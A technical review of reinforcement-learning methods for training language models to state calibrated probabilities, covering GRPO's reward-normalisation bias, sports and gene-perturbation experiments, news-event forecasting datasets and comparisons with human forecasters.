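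The honest forecast's advantage averages 0.04 per event, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The average advantage equals its standard error after about 21 independent events and is twice its standard error after about 84. No event has to be repeated, because the updates from events the model treats as similar add up.

A laboratory result fixed by biology is just as noisy for a model that can't tell which genes will produce it.

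### Extreme forecasts in a simulation and in gene experiments

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compares reinforcement learning algorithms on single yes-or-no outcomes. It starts with a simulation in which the true probabilities are known. The simulation had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own chance of a "yes", drawn at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, it used a table that held, for each category, the probability of stating each number from 0.01 to 0.99. The reward for a stated number was its logarithmic score on the question's one outcome.

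They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on the results of experiments that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down genes' activity. The data covered about 2,000 genes in one type of human cell. Each question gave the model the name of a gene and a list of 15 other genes whose activity marked some feature of the cell. The model then output the probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the first gene would strongly affect that feature. The researchers tested it on genes they had left out of training.

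The algorithms compare each reward with different baselines. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other responses to the same question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average reward of the whole group of responses, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec also tested GRPO without this division.

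| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | AUROC, simulation | Correct, simulation | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Correct, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

In the "correct" figures, a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes". The four algorithms score almost the same on this measure, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

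In the simulation, GRPO trained the model to state 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, those above 50% average 75%, so a model that always states 99% for them is overconfident by 24 points. That is almost exactly the ECE that Bereket and Leskovec measured.

The fault in training also made the forecasts less informative, since a category with a 55% chance and one with a 95% chance both got 0.99. With evenly spread chances, these extreme forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time. Recalibration would change 0.99 to 0.75 and 0.01 to 0.25, lowering the score to 0.1875. Stating the true chances would give 0.167, but no refit of the finished model's forecasts could reach that score, because it could not separate categories with different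 chances that got the same forecast.

The gene results need two qualifications. GRPO's performance on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec deliberately tested a late version to see where the algorithm would end up. Stopping training at the best point would have reduced the damage. The researchers also balanced the data so that half the gene perturbations had strong effects, although such effects are rare in the full dataset. A model calibrated on the balanced set would predict strong effects far too often in ordinary use, unless someone corrected it for the lower base rate.

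### Why dividing by the spread favours overconfidence

To see how the division causes this, suppose half the responses in a group forecast 0.7 and the other half forecast 0.9. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If it doesn't happen, they are −0.49 and −0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.16. When forecasts tend to be above 50%, rewards are more spread out if the event doesn't happen.

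Before the division, the 0.9 forecast is 0.04 above the group's average when the event happens and 0.16 below it otherwise. Its expected advantage is

0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02,

so training makes it less likely. After the division, the gain and the loss are both exactly 1, and the expected advantage becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

Training now makes the overconfident forecast more likely. A proper scoring rule discourages overconfidence because it penalizes confident wrong forecasts more than it rewards confident right ones. The division shrinks the penalty to the same size as the reward, so training favors whichever forecast is closer to the outcome more often.

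Let p be the true chance, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the rewards when the event does and doesn't happen. Bereket and Leskovec show that the division multiplies the weight on each outcome by about 1/σ₁ or 1/σ₀. (GRPO adds a tiny constant to each σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Training therefore rewards the model as if the chance were

p̃ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

In the example, p is 0.7 but p̃ is 0.90. Subtracting the average, by contrast, multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses, which makes the update smaller but doesn't change its direction.

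The bias also feeds on itself. If a model's forecasts cluster tightly around some number m, the standard deviations under the Brier reward are proportional to 1 − m when the event happens and to m when it doesn't. Substituting these into the formula gives

p̃/(1 − p̃) = [p/(1 − p)] × [m/(1 − m)].

Training pushes the model's stated odds towards the true odds multiplied by the odds it already states. If a model correctly states 70%, its target is 84%. Once it reaches 84%, the target moves to 93%, and then to 97%. The target stays fixed only if the true chance is exactly 50%. The logarithmic score gives the same formula, which explains why the simulated forecasts went all the way to 0.99 and 0.01.

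The bias arises because every forecast in the group is scored against the same outcome. When a model instead rates its own answers to a question, some sampled answers are right and others are wrong. In a large group the spread is then about the same each time, so the division mainly changes how much each question counts.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes, where the division can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift probability between options, depending on the spread for each outcome. The paper also tested the division with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on forecasts of news events. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Training on the logarithmic score worsened this to 0.779 with the division and improved it to 0.687 without. The division mainly harmed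 calibration rather than resolution, and accuracy did not change significantly.

A second pair of runs, trained on the Brier score, ended at 0.763 and 0.673, a gap about as large as the first pair's. Part of this gap comes from unusable forecasts, which got the worst possible score. With the division, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were unusable, compared with 3 without it. The first pair is the better test because its numbers of unusable forecasts were nearly equal (10 and 13).

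The division is meant to put questions on a common scale. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that it helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. Removing it can cause problems when training combines several rewards. In *GDPO* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model both for calling software tools correctly and for using the right format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of its outputs had the right format with the division, and none did without it. Ye and colleagues also combined a format reward with a scoring rule and did not have this problem, so it is not inevitable.

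### Past win rates as a training target

Even an unbiased algorithm has to learn from noisy outcomes. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) tried to remove the noise from the reward. They trained models to state the probability that a team would win a National Football League game from the situation at some point in play. Rewarding each forecast according to who won made calibration worse. They attribute this to the noise in a single result and the effect of training on the model's written reasoning.

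Their alternative rewards the model for stating a probability close to how often teams won from similar situations in past games. If a team leads by three points with ten minutes left, for example, the target might be the win rate of earlier teams in roughly that position. The target still comes entirely from outcomes, with no human labels, but it averages the outcomes of many games.

If the target w is the average of n independent results from situations with the same true chance p, its expected value is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. A model rewarded with −(q − w)² for a forecast q therefore does best on average by forecasting p. With p = 0.7 and n = 100, the standard deviation of w is about 0.05. A forecast of 0.7 beats one of 0.9 whenever w is below 0.8, which happens about 98% of the time, compared with 30% for a single result.

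A drawback of averaging is that someone has to decide which situations are similar. If the definition is narrow, each group contains few past games and the target stays noisy, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. A broad definition mixes situations with different chances. Suppose teams in some position win 80% of the time with their usual quarterback and 50% with a substitute, and 10% of the past teams had a substitute. The target is 77% for everyone. A model that knows who is playing would lose reward by using that knowledge, whereas rewards based on single results would, on average, teach it to state 80% and 50%. An averaged target can therefore repair the mapping from situations to probabilities, but it limits discrimination to the features that define the groups.

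The other part of the method concerns the written reasoning, which the reward normally affects too. If a model misreads the score, concludes that a team is 95% likely to win, and the team does win, training reinforces the misreading as well as the estimate. *OpenForecaster*, a project on forecasting news, avoids yes-or-no questions for the same reason, because bad reasoning often leads to a correct guess on them.

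Singh and colleagues kept the reward away from the reasoning in two ways. In direct prediction, the model states a probability without reasoning first. A gradient mask instead lets the model write its reasoning but applies the update only to the forecast. With direct prediction and the win-rate reward, a model with 7 billion parameters became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model that had no training on the task. Masking preserved reasoning that led to the stated forecast, while ordinary training corrupted it. The mask stops training from directly reinforcing arguments that happened to precede a lucky forecast, but training can still affect the reasoning because the same weights produce both.

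### Information that only the betting market had

The betting market still had a slightly better Brier score than the trained model. Because the two were equally well calibrated, the market's advantage must have come from resolution. Singh and colleagues attribute it to live information from the game that the model never received. For instance, a bettor watching the game might see a player limp off the field before the injury affected a summary of the score and clock.

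Their evidence is that three very different predictors (the trained model, the general-purpose model and a simple table of past win rates) had the same Brier score when they worked from the same inputs. If the trained model had failed to use some of the information in its inputs, one of the others might have found it. The trained model therefore seems to have a discriminative limit, set by its inputs, that further feedback on the same inputs could not remove.

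The argument has a gap because the trained model and the table would be expected to agree. The model learned from win rates in similar situations, which is what the table contains. The general-purpose model, a more independent check, matched the others' Brier score despite its worse calibration. This suggests that either it discriminated slightly better or the difference in calibration was too small to matter. A calibration error of three percentage points throughout adds only 0.0009 to the Brier score. A more direct test would be to give the model the live information and see whether it caught up with the market.

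*The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind in cricket that found the opposite fault. The test examined a model that calculates the batting side's chance of winning from the balls left, the wickets and the runs still needed. A more flexible model given the same three facts improved the average logarithmic score by 0.094, while adding whether the batter had settled in changed the flexible model's score by only 0.0004. The original model had enough information but turned it into the wrong probabilities. Two forecasters of the same kind of event can therefore fall short for different reasons, and one can find out which by separately changing the information they use and how they convert it into probabilities.

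### Why outcome rewards worked for genes and failed for football

Bereket and Leskovec kept the data, the reward and the model the same, and removing the division was enough to make the forecasts well calibrated. In the simulation, they also varied how many updates the model made on each batch of responses and how tightly the algorithm limited each update. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 every time, so neither setting explains the miscalibration.

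The same results show that models can learn from single outcomes despite their noise. All three unbiased methods produced good calibration without averaging the outcomes first. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues also trained a well-calibrated 14-billion-parameter model on single outcomes of real events, using another algorithm and a version of GRPO without the division (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 2025).

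Football may nevertheless have been a harder case. A regular season has 272 games but roughly 40,000 plays. If the model gets a reward for its forecast at every play, 40,000 rewards depend on only 272 results, and the model gets the same misleading feedback more than a hundred times from one surprising win. In the gene data, each combination of a gene and a cell feature had its own result. The standard error of a win rate based on 272 independent games is about 3 percentage points, and it is much larger for any particular situation. The model could therefore have fitted chance results in its training games. Using past win rates reduces this problem only if they come from many different games.

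Training on written reasoning does not always harm calibration. Qwen3-4B reasoned before it answered the gene questions, and the rewards applied to its whole response, yet it was well calibrated on new genes. Bereket and Leskovec caution that its forecasts do not necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty. Reasoning can therefore deteriorate while the final probabilities remain good. If that happens, a gradient mask might be worth using to protect the explanations, even if it did not improve calibration.

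Dividing rewards by their spread is another possible cause of the football failure. If the training used standard GRPO, rewards based on single results would have pushed forecasts to extremes for the reason Bereket and Leskovec identified. Replacing each result with a win rate would have removed most of that bias as well as the noise. When the target is always close to 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 always gets the best reward, and dividing all the rewards in a group by the same number cannot change which is best. An improvement from averaged targets therefore fits either explanation.

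An experiment by Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, has the same ambiguity. Levy trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version was rewarded for coming close to the correct answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and drew a single result of 0 or 100, so a problem with the answer 70 had a 70% chance of a result of 100. The third was rewarded only for using the right format. After training, the models gave the correct answer about 75%, 65% and 67.5% of the time, respectively.

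Levy concludes that single outcomes are usually worse than no useful feedback. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference of 2.5 points is only one standard deviation of the results across repeated runs, and each run used just 512 examples. Known probabilities have a much clearer advantage over single outcomes, of about four standard deviations. But in a note added in October 2026, Levy points out that the training used GRPO with the division, and considers the single-outcome results weaker for that reason. The division would have pushed an answer of 70 towards 100 while barely affecting the version with known answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from noise.

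Of the three explanations for the football result, a controlled comparison has isolated only the algorithm, and that comparison used different data. The gene experiments show that neither noisy outcomes nor training on reasoning is enough to prevent good calibration, but either could still do harm when many forecasts share one result. Training the football model on single results without the division, once with the gradient mask and once without it, would distinguish the three explanations. If calibration recovered without the mask, the division was the cause. If it recovered only with the mask, the division and the training of the reasoning were both causes. If it failed in both cases, the most likely remaining cause would be the small number of independent games.

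## Training language models on world events after they resolve

Newspapers report thousands of elections, court rulings and company decisions, most of them unrelated to one another, whereas a football season supplies only 272 results. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to forecast such events, and the models' stated probabilities have usually become better calibrated. Many of these studies report only a Brier score and ECE, which makes it harder to tell whether the models have also become better at distinguishing events that will happen from events that won't.

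### From a news event to a training example

A forecasting question resolves when its outcome becomes known. To turn a resolved question into training data, researchers choose a date before the outcome and show the model only news from before that date. One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model reads summaries of articles from January 15 or earlier, writes out its reasoning and states a probability. A second language model, the resolver, reads later articles and records whether the event happened. The forecast then gets a score, which is the reward for reinforcement learning.

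Researchers can train a model on past events instead of waiting for new ones, as long as those events happened after its training data ends. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that uses live questions and waits for the outcomes. The system trained a model for eight days, and the model's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved from day to day.

Prediction markets supply too few questions for large training runs, so language models now write many of the questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, kept 52,183 after filtering, and made five training passes over them. Turtel and colleagues (2025) showed their model each yes-or-no question only once, in date order, because repeated passes made it memorise the outcomes.

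### Leaked outcomes and wrongly resolved questions

The wording of a question can give away its answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, although the team had told the question-writing model to avoid this. Training a forecasting model on unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways instead of weighing evidence. Search engines can also leak outcomes, because publishers update old articles. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and included only articles from at least a month before the resolution date.

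Choosing only resolved questions causes a less obvious leak. If a dataset from June includes a resolved question about whether something will happen by December, the answer is almost certainly yes, because the question normally couldn't resolve to "no" before December. Turtel and colleagues (2025) avoided this by testing only on questions that had reached their original closing date.

The outcome may also be in the model's original training data. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, tested Qwen3-32B on forecasts dated February 2025 or later. But Qwen3 came out in April 2025 without an official cutoff date, so Chandak and colleagues tested it only on events from May onward. Qwen3 usually treats 2024 events as future events, so any leak in the earlier questions is probably small. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends testing on questions that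 were still unresolved during training, which avoids the problem.

Wrongly resolved questions mainly damage calibration. Suppose the resolver records the opposite outcome for a random share ε of questions. If an event has a true chance p, the probability that the resolver records a "yes" is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p + ε(1 − 2p).

A proper scoring rule teaches the model to state the probability that the resolver will record an event as having happened, instead of the event's true probability. If the resolver gets 5% of outcomes wrong at random, the model learns to state 86% for events with a 90% chance and 14% for events with a 10% chance. The order of the forecasts stays the same, so this is a mapping error. If the resolver mostly misses events that did happen, because it finds no article about them, the model learns to state probabilities that are too low. Testing with the same resolver would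 hide both errors, so questions from an outside forecasting site make a better test.

### Results on Polymarket and Metaculus

In a 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 100,000 generated by software. They then combined seven forecasts for each of 1,265 later Polymarket questions. This ensemble had a Brier score of 0.190 and an ECE of 0.062, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 for the untrained model. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and 0.093. The market price did best, at 0.151 and 0.043.

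*Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al., January 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions with the logarithmic score as the reward. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered the Brier score only to 0.239 and raised ECE to 0.229, so random variation between forecasts was not the main problem.

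The untrained model was a weak starting point. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of −0.693, which is better than the untrained model's logarithmic score of −0.721 (higher is better). *Future-as-Label* has four authors, all of whom work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training. The 2025 study has five authors, three of whom work there.

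### How much of the gain was a better scale

The calibration error in Murphy's decomposition is at least ECE², because an average of squared gaps is never smaller than the square of the average gap. For Qwen3-32B on the Metaculus questions, this lower limit is 0.047 before training and 0.011 after. If the calibration errors equaled these limits, the rest of the Brier score would have fallen from 0.200 to 0.168. The rest is outcome variance minus resolution, and the outcome variance did not change because the questions were the same. Better discrimination would then account for a little under half of the Brier score improvement.

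But the published figures don't determine how much discrimination improved, because calibration error equals ECE² only if every gap is the same size. If half of the untrained model's forecasts were off by 4 percentage points and the other half by 39.5, its ECE would still be 0.218, but its calibration error would be 0.079. The rest of its Brier score would be 0.168, the same as the trained model's, and the whole improvement could have come from better calibration. If instead the trained model's gaps were uneven, discrimination would have improved by more than the first calculation suggests.

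A refit would have lowered the untrained model's score from 0.247 to 0.200 or less, a reduction at least 70% as large as the one from training. The table gives the same calculation for the other test sets. The last row comes from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* and uses the model trained on the logarithmic score.

| Model and test questions | Brier score | ECE | Untrained model's Brier score after a refit | Share of the gain from a refit |
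|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | at most 0.207 | at least 32% |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | at most 0.200 | at least 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, generated questions | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 | at most 0.213 | at least 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b, generated questions | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 | at most 0.174 | at least 58% |

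These figures assume a refit on the test questions, and a refit on other questions would do somewhat worse. Chance also inflates ECE in small samples. With 293 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.06.

*Future-as-Label* does not include three measurements that would answer the question: the full decomposition of the Brier score, AUROC, and the untrained model's score after recalibration on the same 5,120 outcomes. The recalibration would take little compute, since it requires only one forecast per training question and fitting the two parameters of Platt scaling.

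The comparison with Polymarket is clearer, and the market price almost certainly discriminated better than the 14-billion-parameter ensemble. For the ensemble to match it, the ensemble's mean squared calibration error would have to be at least 0.041. That would mean a root mean square gap of about 20 percentage points between its forecasts and the observed frequencies, which is very unlikely because the average gap was only 6 points. Part of the model's disadvantage probably came from its inputs, since it saw only news headlines.

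### Studies that measured more than calibration

In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues reported training gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions in five runs, each with a different proper scoring rule as the reward. They tested it on 965 other questions and measured AUROC, the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. AUROC rose from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751. When they repeated the training three times each with the logarithmic and Brier rewards, both averaged 0.740, only 0.015 higher than before training.

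Averaging improved the ranking about as much as training did. The median of five forecasts from the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.742, but its ECE was still 0.107. Training may therefore have improved the ranking partly by making individual forecasts less erratic, but it also repaired the scale, which averaging could not do. Medians of the trained models' forecasts had AUROCs between 0.747 and 0.771, so training kept some advantage in ranking.

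The study also estimated how much of the improvement came from lower bias, better information and lower noise. Lower bias accounted for about 60% under both the logarithmic and the Brier reward. Better information accounted for 13% under the logarithmic reward and 37% under the Brier reward, and lower noise accounted for the rest. The untrained model seems to have stated probabilities that were too high, which is a kind of bias that a refit can remove. Only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities more often.

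The choice of proper scoring rule also affected calibration. One of the five, Beta(8,8), gives most of its weight to errors near 50%, so it hardly distinguishes a forecast of 90% from one of 99%. It left ECE at 0.095, only slightly better than before training. In theory, honest forecasts score best on average under all five rules, but in these runs the model had only 200 training steps to learn this.

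In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast. The model's accuracy on questions with two or more options rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Temperature scaling does not change accuracy, so it could not have produced all of the gains.

To find the source of the gains, Ye and colleagues took the articles the model had found before and after training and gave them to several models that could not search. Every model forecast better from the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016 on a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. But when the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. More than half of that advantage, 0.035, remained when neither model had any articles.

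Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 for giving every option the same probability. The trained model scored 0.765. Training had therefore mainly taught the model not to be confident without evidence. The trained model's further advantage with articles could come from reading them better or from converting evidence into probabilities more accurately.

Ye and colleagues also trained the model to forecast each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training examples. It scored 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on one date per event. Using the same outcome for about four forecasts evidently did no harm, but forecasting throughout a football game would use each result for many more.

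### OpenForecaster and factual questions

Chandak and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, mostly on questions without fixed options, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model gives one answer and its confidence q in that answer. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its score is

y − (q − y)².

Higher scores are better, and a model that honestly states its confidence p has an expected score of p². The score therefore rewards attempting hard questions very little, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average. After training on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added a separate reward of 1 for a right answer, which raises the expected value of the 5% guess to 0.0525 without changing the best confidence to state.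 "Unknown" then fell to about 4% of answers.

On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster scored better than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, and was more accurate than before training. But the training method may not suit every setting. When Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score improved on one benchmark and worsened on another, and the model searched for less news than before.

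The scoring formula makes it possible to say something about discrimination. Averaged over many answers, the score equals

accuracy² + resolution − calibration error.

In a smaller run on 20,000 questions, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4% and the score from −0.009 to 0.086. The untrained model could have achieved about half of that gain, reaching 0.037, by stating 19.3% confidence in every answer. The trained model's score exceeds its squared accuracy by 0.036, so its resolution was at least 0.036. The untrained model's resolution is unknown because a large calibration error could have offset it in the score.

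Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster without news articles on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and on the broader exams GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Calibration improved on all three, so the training had taught it more than the base rates of news questions. However, lowering confidence across the board would also improve calibration in an overconfident model. The researchers suggest replacing answers with less than 10% confidence with "I do not know". How many errors this avoids, and how many right answers it discards, depends on discrimination, meaning how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

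Some forecasting models remain overconfident after reinforcement learning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* examines Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which also started from Qwen3-8B and learned from the same collection of questions. Probes of its activations had much lower ECE than its stated confidence. The researchers had fitted the probes to outcomes, so the lower ECE shows that the model's stated confidence still needed rescaling, but not necessarily that its activations held information its stated confidence didn't reflect.

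### Comparisons with human forecasters

The best AI forecasting systems are now close to the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

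In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

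Half the questions in ForecastBench come from prediction platforms, and people and models could see a recent market price for them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although the superforecasters and one AI system came close. A system that copies the price gets the market's calibration and discrimination without any forecasting skill of its own.

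These contests provide little evidence about the value of training on outcomes, because many leading systems combine off-the-shelf models with better research. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* directly compares the two approaches. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions. On a logarithmic scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 when it had Mantic's research and forecasting tools. Without them, training added only about 3 points, and the model's score stayed below that of the untrained model that had them.
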